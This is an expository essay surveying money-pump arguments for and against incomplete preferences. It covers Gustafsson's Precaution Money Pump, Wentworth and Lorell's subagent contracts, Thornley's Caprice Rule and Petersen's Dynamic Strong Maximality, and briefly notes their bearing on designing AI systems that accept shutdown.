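At the fourth offer, she chooses between A at (10, 0) and B− at (−1, 9). The egg is higher in the market ranking and the album is higher in the family ranking, so she has a preference gap and may choose either.

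At the third offer, accepting gives her B at (0, 10). Refusing may give her A or B−. She prefers B to B−, which is a point lower on both rankings, and she does not prefer A to B. Refusing may therefore turn out worse than accepting and cannot turn out better. Precaution requires her to take the album now, while it is free.

At the second offer, accepting gives her A−− at (8, −2). If she refuses, she will take the album at the next offer, so refusing gives her B at (0, 10). The rankings order these two outcomes differently, so she may accept or refuse.

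At the first offer, accepting gives her A− at (9, −1). Refusing may give her A−−, which she likes less than A−, or B, which she does not prefer to A−. Precaution therefore requires her to accept, and she pays a dollar for an egg she already owned.

A does not appear among the outcomes she compares at the first offer, because the trader includes the fourth offer to remove it. Since she might one day pay a dollar for the album, she would take the album at the third offer, so she never expects to end up keeping the egg. The second offer then makes refusal risky in the same way, with the egg in place of the album. In effect, the trader uses the downward sequence twice, and each time he profits from her effort to avoid it.

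Unlike the earlier arrangements, this is a forcing pump. The trader collects his dollar at once and never has to part with the album. With these scores, he could ask for almost $10 in the first offer, as long as the second payment is larger than the first and still below $10. If the second payment were $10, the twice-soured egg would tie with the album on the market ranking and fall far below it on the family ranking. She would then prefer the album, so the second offer would no longer give her a reason to accept the first.

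Gustafsson adds that the exploiter can raise the total by adding rounds before the original series. For example, the trader could first get four extra offers: to keep the egg for $2, keep it for $3, swap it for the album and $1, or swap it for the album and $2. If she refused all four, the original series would begin, and she would pay $1 for the egg. By the same reasoning as before, she now pays $2 at the first offer. Each further round adds another dollar, provided that losing money does not change how she compares the egg with the album.

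The reasoning seems to assume a great deal about the woman's confidence in herself. She would reach the fourth offer only by making a choice that precaution forbids, and a person who has just been irrational might not trust herself to be rational next time. Gustafsson therefore gives a second version of the argument. It assumes only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to be, at points she can reach without an irrational choice:

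- Suppose she could reach offers 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. At offer 4 she might then do either thing, so refusing offer 3 would be irrational. But she has to refuse offer 3 to reach offer 4, so the supposition is false.
- Suppose she could reach offers 2 and 3 in this way. The previous step showed that at least one of her first three refusals is irrational, so it must be the third. She would therefore take the album at offer 3 and might do either thing at offer 2. That makes refusing offer 1 irrational, which again contradicts the supposition.
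- Suppose she could reach offer 2 in this way. At least one of her first two refusals is irrational, so it must be the second. She would therefore accept A−− at offer 2. She prefers A− to A−−, so refusing offer 1 is irrational, and this supposition is false too.

She must therefore accept the first offer. This version requires no assumption about how she would behave after a lapse, which is the kind of assumption that critics of backward induction usually attack.

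### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions. In plain words, they are:

- The agent reasons backward at points it can reach without an irrational choice.
- It is irrational to pay for what one could have kept by walking away (the Principle of Unexploitability).
- Every gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options.
- If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.
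- Only what the agent can still reach bears on what it should choose (decision-tree separability).
- Three premises yield the precaution: that it is irrational to give up a thing and later choose its soured version, that an irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, and that the rationality of a choice does not depend on what the agent later does. Anyone who accepts the precaution outright can do without them.
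- The Precaution Money Pump is possible.
- Preferences are irrational if they would make an otherwise rational agent violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation (the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability).

The assumption of symmetry is essential because the trader sours both goods. Suppose that souring the album at all made the woman prefer the egg, while the gap survived small sourings of the egg. She would then keep the egg at the fourth offer, so at the third she would have nothing to guard against and could take either good. Paying for the egg at the first or second offer might then leave her worse off than refusing and could not leave her better off, so she would refuse both times and pay nothing.

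The model with two rankings supports Gustafsson's view that the perplexity behind a gap is symmetrical, though the margins may be very unequal. The gap remains if the egg is soured by less than its lead on the market ranking, or if the album is soured by less than its lead on the family ranking. If the album scored only (0, 1), paying a dollar would bring it to (−1, 0), and she would prefer the egg at (10, 0), so the trader would have to charge less. If no coin were small enough, he could sour the album with a small chance of losing a dollar. Gustafsson proposes such lotteries for agents who care only about things that come in whole units. The trader would then get the money only some of the time, but he would still risk nothing.

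Some prospects may be impossible to sour. For example, someone might be unable to compare existing with never having existed, and it is hard to see how never having existed could be made slightly worse. Gustafsson excludes such cases by restricting the principle to outcomes that the agent could face in some decision.

A trader could run the pump even on choices that can't be undone, though its possibility looks more doubtful there than with eggs and albums. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student must choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. He can't do one and then trade it for the other, but all four offers concern what he will finally do, so a trader could make them before he has done anything.

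### From one losing case to irrational preferences

Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, it doesn't matter that the woman will probably never meet such a trader, who would need to know her preferences well and whose offers she would all need to know in advance. On Gustafsson's account, a money-pump argument need only show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for nothing in *some* possible situation. He regards the structure of preferences much like that of a bridge, which can be flawed even if no lorry heavy enough to expose the flaw ever crosses.

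*Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether exploitability always proves irrationality. It compares cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, the principle that a person's present confidence in something should match the confidence she expects to have later. A guest who expects to be overconfident about her driving after a few drinks violates Reflection. A bookmaker who knew this could profit from her, but she seems sensible while sober.

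A pump also shows little unless agents without the supposed fault can avoid it. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) make an argument of the same general kind in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, and they acknowledge this point in a note. They write that such arguments need a companion result showing that suitable preferences are not open to exploitation, and that their proponents must also answer the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. In his book, Gustafsson maintains that agents who obey expected utility theory avoid exploitation if they use foresight.

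The woman would avoid the Precaution Money Pump if she had complete preferences. Suppose she added her two scores. The egg and the album would each get 10, A− and B− would each get 8, and A−− would get 6. At the fourth offer, she would keep the egg, because 10 is more than 8. At the third, she would be indifferent between the egg and the album. She would refuse the first two offers, since either would leave her with less than 10, and she would end with the egg or the album without losing anything. Weighing the scores differently might make her prefer one to the other, but it would protect her equally well.

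However, an agent can avoid money pumps without having complete preferences. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally define invulnerability to money pumps and show that behaviour can meet this definition without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. This does not refute Gustafsson, who also relies on other assumptions, but it does mean that the wish to avoid exploitation cannot establish Completeness without them.

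Even if the woman pays in the pump, one may hesitate to blame her preferences, because in a sense she could never have kept the egg. At the first offer, she cannot make herself refuse the third. Gustafsson considers this objection in the case of the professor whose preferences run in a circle. He answers that the target is the professor's preferences, since they are the reason he cannot count on himself to make the later choices. He adds that the professor's first choice is not the target and may well be rational given those preferences.

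That answer is less straightforward for the woman. The professor's strict preferences would make him accept the later offers. The woman does not prefer the album to the egg, and she takes it at the third offer because of the rule about risk. An agent with exactly her preferences and no such rule could refuse all four offers and keep the egg. The pump therefore shows that preference gaps and the rule together can leave an agent worse off, and a defender of gaps may choose to give up the rule.

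Giving up precaution also creates a problem, and Gustafsson's case is strongest here. Without precaution, an agent may trade A+ for B and then B for A without ever acting irrationally. A defender of gaps must then either find something wrong with one of the two swaps or accept that a fully informed agent can throw away a dollar without making any mistake. Gustafsson finds the second option unacceptable. The first requires a better account of how an agent with gaps should choose.

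### Whether anyone could rank everything

Gustafsson treats preferences as dispositions, so if rationality requires Completeness, an agent needs only a procedure for ranking options when it compares them. It doesn't need to hold an opinion about every possible pair of options, which no human mind could do. He notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their original treatment of expected utility, required only that a person presented with any two alternatives can tell which she prefers or that she is indifferent.

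This deals with the limits of memory. It does not help the woman with the egg and the album, who has compared them and found that she cannot rank them. She lacks a procedure that gives an answer in this case. She could easily adopt one, such as adding the two scores, but the money pump gives her no reason to weigh money and family equally rather than two to one, because any exchange rate between the two rankings would protect her. On Gustafsson's view, rationality requires her to have a complete ranking but does not determine which one, and she may feel that no ranking she adopts expresses what she cares about.

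### Gustafsson's later argument and what depends on it

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues for Completeness without relying on any of the other basic axioms, but his arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all rely on Completeness. If preference gaps are rational, those arguments fail as they stand.

The issue also affects theories about unknown odds. Elga and Gustafsson describe a patient who must choose among three treatments, each of which will either cure her or kill her at once. Doctors have studied one thoroughly and put its chance of success at exactly 50 per cent. The other two are new, and she knows only that exactly one of them would cure her. Many people prefer the treatment with the known odds. According to some theories, including those of Isaac Levi and Truman Bewley, agents who are sensitive to this difference also have incomplete preferences. Elga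 and Gustafsson's own argument assumes complete preferences. They offer no new money pump against agents with incomplete preferences, but refer to Gustafsson's book and a later paper of his.

That paper is *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, which they list as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. They cite both it and the book for the claim that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to money pumps, so the conclusion has not changed. As the title indicates, the new argument is about behaviour. The 2022 version starts from a gap in how an agent would mentally rank two things, and an economist who identifies preferences with choices could reject that starting point. Such an economist would find it harder to dismiss an argument that started from the choices themselves.

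## The view that the agent should trade only for something it prefers

An agent with preference gaps can protect itself from traders by keeping what it has unless it can exchange it for something it strictly prefers. Under the Maximization Rule, the woman may take either the egg or the album, but under this policy she must keep whichever she already has.

The rule protects her because every trade she makes under it gives her something she prefers to what she held just before. Strict preference is transitive, so after any number of trades she holds either what she started with or something she prefers to it. If her payments count as part of her holding, no trader can leave her with a soured version of what she had at the start. She doesn't need to know what offers are coming or predict her own later choices.

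| Arrangement | What she does under the rule | Final holding | Could she have had something she prefers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward sequence | Refuses the album | A+ | No |
| Paying cycle | Buys the upgrade, then refuses the album | A+, with 0.5 paid | No |
| Precaution Money Pump | Refuses all four offers | A | No |
| Upward sequence | Refuses the album | A | Yes, A+ |

The Precaution Money Pump fails here because the woman simply compares the egg with the egg minus a dollar, and refuses.

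Gustafsson can answer this view from his own premises. If trading only for something one prefers is a requirement of rationality, it conflicts with decision-tree separability. A woman who holds the egg and could swap it for the album can reach the same two results as a woman who holds the album and could swap it for the egg, yet the rule requires each to keep what she has. If the rule is only a habit, his argument for precaution still applies to an agent who follows it, however sure she is that she will keep to it. The rule therefore defeats his money pump only for those who already reject one of his premises.

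### A committee in which every member has a veto

The rule is a natural one for groups. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member prefers to have pepperoni, whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other prefers to have mushrooms, whether or not there is pepperoni. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings, but they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth interprets their lack of preference as a preference for keeping what they have. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would go back and forth between the two pizzas as long as switching cost nothing.

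A committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each member contributes one ranking, and the *order dimension* of the preferences is the smallest number of rankings needed to represent them. The egg, the egg with a dollar and the album need two, the market ranking and the family ranking. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

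Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which is usually considered a model of efficiency. Its traders make an exchange only when none of them loses by it, so they never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. Two markets can start with the same traders and arrive at the same prices by different paths, yet hold different portfolios because different traders grew rich along the way. In general, no single utility function describes such a market. If a market can be this hard to exploit without complete preferences, it is less obvious that a person needs them.

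The result about committees concerns preferences, though, and doesn't establish how an agent should choose. A woman who tosses a coin between the egg and the album can have the same two rankings as one who always keeps what she has. In a real committee, nothing changes without agreement because each member has a veto, but a single person needs some other reason to give each of her conflicting attitudes a veto.

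### Keeping the status quo as a rational policy

The economist Michael Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences* (2025), offers such a reason. Someone who is of several minds about her options may require all her conflicting attitudes to favor a trade before she gives up what she has. Choosing arbitrarily would endanger goals she can identify, such as having more wealth. Keeping what she has is the most obvious way to remove that danger.

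Mandler thinks this explains several well-known findings of behavioural economics, including the endowment effect, in which people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. The model with two rankings produces something similar. Whether the woman holds the egg or the album, a trader must add $10 to the other before she will swap. An observer who inferred her tastes from her trades would conclude that she places a higher value on whichever object she owns.

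Behavioural economists usually explain such behaviour by letting a person's preferences change with her possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats the same person with different possessions as different agents. One can then no longer judge whether a decision made her better or worse off. If she has a preference gap, her preferences can stay the same whichever object she owns.

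Her choices still look inconsistent to an economist who infers her preferences from them. She refuses to trade A for B or B for A+, but she trades A for A+ when offered it directly. Read as a ranking, these choices put A above B, B above A+, and A+ above A. Mandler defends intransitive choices as rational in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) and in *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), a chapter of his book. In the chapter, he argues that an agent can choose this way without making decisions that leave it worse off.

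Philosophers and psychologists have taken up similar ideas. Toby Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that rational agents may regard some options as incommensurate and reasonably keep to the status quo. He proposes this as an alternative to Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels's view that "better than" is not transitive. In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people keep the status quo and why sunk costs influence them.

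People cling to what they have, but this is weak evidence that they should, since laziness or the bother of trading would produce much the same behaviour. The argument about harm is stronger, and the proof above supports it as long as harm means ending up with less than one had at the start. In the upward sequence, the woman ends up with exactly what she had, but she could have had a dollar more. Mandler recommends judging people's interests by the outcomes of their decisions and not by the usual axioms. By that standard, her refusal to trade in the upward sequence was a mistake.

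### Why looking ahead does not help

One might blame this mistake on myopia, because a myopic agent with complete preferences can make a similar one. If it holds A and can get A+ only by first accepting A−, it refuses A− and never gets A+. With foresight, this agent would accept A−, because it could be certain that it would later exchange A− for A+.

Foresight doesn't help a woman who follows the keep-what-you-hold rule get the extra dollar. If she takes the album, she will keep it at the next offer, because she does not prefer A+ to the album. She can predict this from the start, so the first swap amounts to exchanging the egg for the album. She does not prefer the album to the egg, so she refuses. She could get the extra dollar only if she could count on herself to break the rule at the second offer.

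A two-member committee has the same difficulty. The member who dislikes the first swap would agree to it if he could rely on the other member to allow the second, but once the first swap is done, the other member has good reason to veto the second.

### A contract over pizza toppings

In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind about the committee. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that its members would do better to sign a contract. The two friends in the pizza example are the writers themselves, and they value the toppings as follows:

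| Topping | Role in the money pump | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | A | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | A+ | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | B | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so before any offers arrive they agree to a contract in which John gives up his veto on the swap to anchovy and, in exchange, David gives up his veto on the swap to pepperoni. As a pair, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps. In the upward sequence, they now go from mushroom to pepperoni every time.

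The contract can be a bad deal for one of the friends if the two kinds of swap are not equally common. Suppose they have a 1/4 chance of starting with mushroom and a 3/4 chance of starting with anchovy. They then get one offer to exchange their pizza for another, whose topping is equally likely to be any of the three. The next table gives the chance of each final topping and the average value to each friend, all in twelfths.

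| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 2 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 31 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 30 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 32 |

With no contract, they swap only if they have mushroom and the offer is pepperoni, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. If both sign a contract giving up their vetoes, they also swap mushroom for anchovy with probability 1/12 and anchovy for pepperoni with probability 3/12. David then loses his favourite topping often enough that his average falls from 31/12 to 30/12, so he would refuse to sign.

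Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. When the friends sign the contract, they hold a lottery in which David has a 1/3 chance of giving up his veto. The chance of swapping anchovy for pepperoni falls to 1/12, which equals the chance of swapping mushroom for anchovy. Anchovy is now as likely as it was without a contract, and a probability of 1/12 has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, so both friends gain.

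If David keeps his veto in the lottery, the pair still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. But because John has given up his veto, the pair now prefers either topping to mushroom. A utility function can represent this by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number and mushroom a lower one.

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that the probabilities can be balanced in general. Anchovy becomes steadily more common as John becomes more likely to give up his veto, and less common as David becomes more likely to give up his. If anchovy is rarer than before when both are certain to give up their vetoes, as in the example, one can lower David's probability until anchovy is as common as it was. If anchovy is more common, one can lower John's instead. This works only if both kinds of swap come up. If the friends never had the chance to exchange anchovy for pepperoni, John's concession would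 only bring them more anchovy, and he would gain nothing from the contract.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude from this that the troublesome gaps are unstable. As long as a trio like mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy remains, the committee's members can all gain from another contract. Unless their bargaining breaks down, they will keep making contracts until a utility function fits the committee's preferences. The same would apply to traders in a market, so if a market still lacks a utility function, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. But the fee has to cover the cost of designing the contracts and persuading people to sign them, and a market could keep its gaps because that cost is too high.

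Wentworth and Lorell discuss several limits of their argument. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, although betting or buying insurance might solve this. The friends are also oddly inconsistent, since they consider future offers when they sign the contract but only the pizza in front of them when they trade. This makes more sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, shapes the preferences beforehand.

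### Thornley's replies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using preference gaps to build AI systems that could be shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an obstacle to that proposal. Thornley replies that they consider only one way of choosing with gaps, a myopic version of the veto. His own rule would require an agent that knows A+ is available to plan to get it, and the agent can do so without acquiring a new preference.

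An agent that doesn't know about A+ may well keep A, but Thornley doubts that this counts as choosing a dominated result. He compares it to not buying a lottery ticket that you didn't know would win. More importantly, the agent has no reason to change its preferences because of a loss it never discovers. His essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) makes a similar point about money pumps generally. If an agent doesn't know its future offers or can't reason backward from them, one can blame its loss on that limitation rather than on its preferences.

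In the remaining case, a designer who looks ahead sets the preferences of a myopic agent. Thornley finds the result interesting there, but he points out that money-pump arguments were supposed to give the agent itself a reason to have complete preferences.

He also argues that completing the preferences may not help even the designer. Suppose that the agent will face one of two pumps and can't tell which:

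- In the A+ pump, it chooses between A and B, and if it takes B, it can later have A+. Taking A is therefore the mistake.
- In the B+ pump, it chooses between A and B, and if it takes A, it can later have B+. Taking B is therefore the mistake.

If the agent takes A with probability *p* and the pumps are equally likely, its chance of a dominated result is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. The chance remains 0.5 even if the designer makes the agent always take A or always take B. A myopic agent must rank B above A to escape the A+ pump and A above B to escape the B+ pump, so no ranking lets it escape both.

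If the A+ pump has a probability of 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, the chance becomes 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*. The designer can lower this to 0.4 by making the agent always take B. Lowering it further requires giving the agent foresight, and Thornley thinks an agent with foresight can avoid both pumps while keeping its preference gaps. Always taking B also means the agent can never end up with A or B+. The designer has shifted probability between results separated by a preference gap, so it isn't clear that the new mix of results is better than the old one.

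Thornley adds that a designer shouldn't always try to make dominated results as rare as possible. He describes a case in which the agent's preferences are complete and taking A− sometimes leads to A+. Suppose that A−, A and A+ are worth 0, 10 and 11, and that taking A− leads to A+ with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the agent with A−. An agent that always takes A− gets a dominated result 40 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for one that always takes A. But its average result is worth only 6.6, against 10. If A− were worth 9 instead, the average from taking A− would be 10.2, and the designer would do well to make the agent trade down. Commitments can therefore help myopic agents without gaps, so the benefit to an agent with gaps is a weak argument against gaps.

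Thornley's two-pump calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to take A in both pumps, which makes the keep-what-you-hold rule look better than it would under some other assumptions. Suppose instead that the agent starts with A in the A+ pump and with B in the B+ pump. Under the rule, it keeps what it starts with both times, so its chance of a dominated result is 1. A designer could make it rank B+ above A and A above B. It would still keep A in the A+ pump, but in the B+ pump it would trade B for A and then A for B+. Its chance of a dominated result would fall to 0.5, and by its original preferences it would do better in one pump and no worse in the other. In this case, Wentworth and Lorell are right that completing the preferences is a pure gain, though it prevents only half of the dominated results.

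### Commitments that leave the gap in place

Thornley's replies are a better defense of preference gaps than of the keep-what-you-hold rule. In the upward sequence, a woman who follows the rule ends up with A even if she knows every offer and predicts her own choices correctly. She has a good reason to commit herself in advance, as Wentworth and Lorell argue.

To get A+, she only needs to commit to these two swaps. She could promise a friend that she will make both swaps if a trader offers her the album and then the egg with a dollar. If somebody offered the next day just to swap the egg for the album, the promise would not apply, and she would still have no preference between them.

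John and David's contract is much broader, because it covers every swap of mushroom for anchovy, whether or not pepperoni is available afterwards. Myopic friends may need a contract that broad, since they can't tell which swaps lead to pepperoni. A woman who knows her future offers can make a narrower commitment and leave her other preferences unchanged. Wentworth objects that agents often don't know which offers they will get.

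## The view that the agent should choose by a plan

A promise to a friend can tie the swap for the album to the later swap for the egg with a dollar. The woman could get the same result by treating the two swaps as one plan and comparing its outcome with those of her other plans. On this view, an agent may keep its preference gaps and settle them however it likes, as long as it avoids plans that end in something less preferred than another result it could have had.

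### Refusing what is worse than something already turned down

Thornley's first proposal is a policy: if an agent has turned down X, and strictly prefers X to Y, it will not later choose Y. In the downward sequence, the woman turns down A+ when she takes the album. The trader then offers her A. She prefers A+ to A, so she refuses and keeps the album. Refusing goes against none of her preferences, since she does not prefer A to the album.

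Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and that it can reason by backward induction. Take an agent that can either choose X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z:

1. Since the agent looks ahead, it goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
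2. Suppose it goes on, and the policy then makes it act against a preference. The policy must exclude one option, say Y, because the agent prefers X to Y. It must also leave the agent with Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Z.
4. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

The argument extends to larger trees. If the policy excludes Y because the agent turned down X, it also excludes anything worse than Y, since that is worse than X too. So an allowed option is never worse than an excluded one. The agent needs foresight only to make sure that it will always have an allowed option.

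The professor with circular preferences shows why transitivity matters. Suppose he turns down the full professorship to choose between the associate post and the assistant post. That seems sensible, since he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. But the policy now excludes the associate post, because he prefers the full professorship he turned down. He has to take the assistant post, although he prefers the associate post.

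It also matters whether the woman knows in advance what she will be offered. If she gave up A+ for the album, and the trader then unexpectedly took the album back and made her choose between A and A−, the policy would rule out both options because both are worse than A+.

Even with full knowledge, she can follow this policy in the upward sequence and still end up with A when she could have had A+. The trader offers her A+ only after she has taken the album, so if she refuses the album, she keeps A without ever having turned down A+. She needs a rule that also covers what she could get later.

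### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's fuller proposal, the Caprice Rule, is for an agent with several utility functions, such as the woman's market and family rankings. It has two parts:

1. Do not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that is at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one.
2. Choose arbitrarily, or by chance, among the sequences that remain.

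The first part implies the earlier policy about options the agent has turned down. It also implies a matching policy about the future, that the agent will not settle for an option if it will be able to get one it prefers. The woman needs this second policy in the upward sequence. Making both swaps leaves her higher on both rankings, so the policy rules out keeping A.

The rule restricts her choice only when one of the available results is better than another. If someone offers her A or B with no further choices to follow, she may choose either, and the same is true of A+ and B.

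### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule that does not depend on utility functions. (Petersen is not the Peterson who applied the money pump to options on a par.) Petersen wanted to test Thornley's idea that preference gaps could help people build AI systems that accept being switched off. An AI system that foreseeably left itself worse off would be of limited use, so Petersen asks whether an agent with gaps can avoid this.

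The rule builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), in which the philosopher Bradley holds that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they meet a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. Under this condition, if each option in a chain is at least as preferred as the next, the last option is never strictly preferred to the first. The woman's preferences meet this condition, but the coffee drinker's do not, because he is indifferent between three lumps and two and between two and one, yet prefers three to one.

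For agents with consistent preferences, Bradley proposes a rule called Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any option if it is indifferent between that option and one already eliminated. Suppose someone prefers a necklace to a ring, is indifferent between the ring and a bracelet, and has a preference gap between the necklace and the bracelet. The ordinary Maximization Rule would let her take the bracelet, because she prefers neither of the others to it. Under Strong Maximality, she eliminates the ring and then the bracelet, leaving only the necklace. If her preferences were transitive, she would prefer the necklace to the bracelet, and the two rules would give the same result.

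Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, applies this test to plans and adds a condition about the past. At each point, the agent may follow a plan if:

1. the plan is acceptable under Strong Maximality among the plans still available; and
2. no other plan that was acceptable at an earlier point strictly dominated it then.

The second condition only breaks ties between plans that already satisfy the first, so it never makes the agent choose something less preferred. In the downward sequence, once the woman holds the album, the first condition allows her either to keep it or to swap it for A. But at the start, A+ dominated A, so the second condition requires her to keep the album.

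The rules differ mainly in how they handle reconsideration. Under the Caprice Rule, she judges a series of trades as a whole, including the swap she has already made. DSM lets her reconsider at every point, and its second condition takes into account what she could have had before. DSM also works for preferences that are consistent but not transitive, whereas comparing results on every utility function always produces transitive preferences. For the woman with the egg and the album, whose preferences are transitive, the two rules allow the same results whenever she knows all the offers.

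### The rules at work

The table shows which final holdings each proposal allows in the three arrangements and in the Precaution Money Pump. In that pump, the trader makes four offers that lead her to pay for her own egg. Paid holdings in the cycle include the payment of 0.5.

| Arrangement | Allowed by Thornley's first policy | Allowed by the Caprice Rule | Allowed by DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward sequence | A+ or B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
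| Upward sequence | A, B or A+ | B or A+ | B or A+ |
| Paying cycle | A, paid A+ or paid B | Paid A+ or paid B | Paid A+ or paid B |
| Precaution Money Pump | A−, A or B | A or B | A or B |

Neither the Caprice Rule nor DSM allows a dominated result, but both permit more than Gustafsson's precaution does. In the downward sequence, precaution requires the woman to keep A+, but if she has a plan, she may take the album because she will not make the second swap.

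In the paying cycle, she must buy the upgrade, because the paid A+ dominates A. She may then keep the upgraded egg or swap it for the album. In this arrangement she can get the album only by buying the upgrade first, so the 0.5 she pays for the upgrade is in effect part of the album's price. If the trader also offered the album directly for the plain egg, she could have it at (0, 10) instead of (−0.5, 9.5), and both rules would forbid the more expensive route.

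The Precaution Money Pump is a harder test because Gustafsson built it to make a cautious agent pay. She can get A by refusing all four offers, or B by accepting the third. A dominates A− and A−−, and B dominates B−, so the Caprice Rule excludes every sequence in which she pays.

Reasoning backward from the last offer under DSM gives the same answer. At that fourth offer, she must either keep the egg or pay a dollar to swap it for the album. She has a preference gap between the two, but she has just refused the album when it was free, so the second condition makes her keep the egg. Refusing the third offer is therefore no longer risky, because she knows she will end with the egg. She may accept the free album or wait, and either way she has no reason to pay a dollar or two for what she already has. The argument for paying began with the claim that she might either keep the egg or swap it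 at the fourth offer. Gustafsson would defend that claim with decision-tree separability, since by then she can no longer get the album for free.

Thornley's first policy excludes B− at the fourth offer and A−− at the second, because by then the agent has turned down something better. But at the first offer she has not turned down anything, so the policy alone does not forbid her to pay a dollar. It only removes the reason for paying, since it ensures that refusing will lead to A or B, neither of which is worse than A−.

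A plan also works in the case of the two drinks, where precaution could not help. The agent first chooses between A+ and B+, and may then exchange A+ for B or B+ for A. Since A+ dominates A and B+ dominates B, the Caprice Rule and DSM let her take either sweetened option but require her to keep it.

### What Petersen proves

Petersen distinguishes two ways an agent can be safe. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit either. An opportunistic agent is always unexploitable, but the reverse is not true.

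A myopic version of the woman in the Precaution Money Pump is unexploitable without being opportunistic. She refuses the first two offers because she prefers her egg to the same egg minus a dollar. She has a preference gap between the egg and the album, so she may refuse the third offer, then accept the fourth and end up with B−. Her preferences did not compel her to do this, but she has paid a dollar for an album she could have had for free.

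Petersen's results cover agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences that do not change during the trades. They differ according to how the agent deliberates:

| How the agent deliberates | Rule | When it knows the whole tree | When chance plays a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopically | Strong Maximality | Unexploitable | No result |
| Naively, making a new plan at each point | DSM | Opportunistic | Opportunistic, with a restriction on probabilities |
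| By backward induction | Strong Maximality | Not always opportunistic | No general guarantee |
| By backward induction | DSM | Opportunistic | Opportunistic, without that restriction |

The first result is compatible with Gustafsson's description of a pump that forces an agent with preference gaps to pay, because Petersen and Gustafsson mean different things by "force". Petersen asks whether preferences alone compel the loss. A loop of trades could do that only if some chain of preferences led back to its start and included at least one strict preference, and Suzumura consistency excludes such chains. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent's preferences and the rule of precaution together compel the loss.

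The result for naive agents is more surprising, since without DSM a naive agent can lose in the downward sequence. Petersen proves that a plan the agent finds acceptable now will stay acceptable as it carries the plan out. Conversely, if the agent later finds some continuation acceptable, it would have approved of it at the start. When the agent knows the whole tree, it can reach every undominated result and no dominated one. (For preferences that are not transitive, "undominated" here means acceptable under Strong Maximality.)

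When chance plays a part, the naive agent needs the restriction that the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A trader who offers A+ only to people he expects to refuse it would violate this restriction, because the woman's plan would affect her chance of getting the offer.

Backward induction with DSM works even against such a trader. Since ordinary backward induction stops at a gap, Petersen splits the problem into parts. In each part, the agent assumes it will make a particular choice at the gap and works out the best plan given that choice. It then compares the plans from the different parts. With Strong Maximality alone, this can still lead to a dominated result, because each comparison covers only some of the options. For example, A is acceptable when the agent compares it only with B, but not when the comparison also includes A+, and DSM adds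 this missing comparison.

A third kind of agent, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called *resolute*, picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer to do something else. It also avoids following a plan that was dominated at the start, but it may have to act against its present preferences, which DSM does not require.

Cubitt and Sugden's earlier result about behaviour is more general. They show that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps and meet a further requirement, which they call maximal opportunism, while satisfying none of the usual consistency assumptions. They derive choices that fit a complete and transitive ranking and obey the sure-thing principle only by combining maximal opportunism with two further conditions. Under the sure-thing principle, a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which both have the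 same result.

Cubitt and Sugden's result and Petersen's support each other. Cubitt and Sugden show that some behaviour without the usual consistency is safe, while Petersen gives a particular rule and shows that it protects every agent with preferences of a certain kind.

### Which offers the agent has to know about

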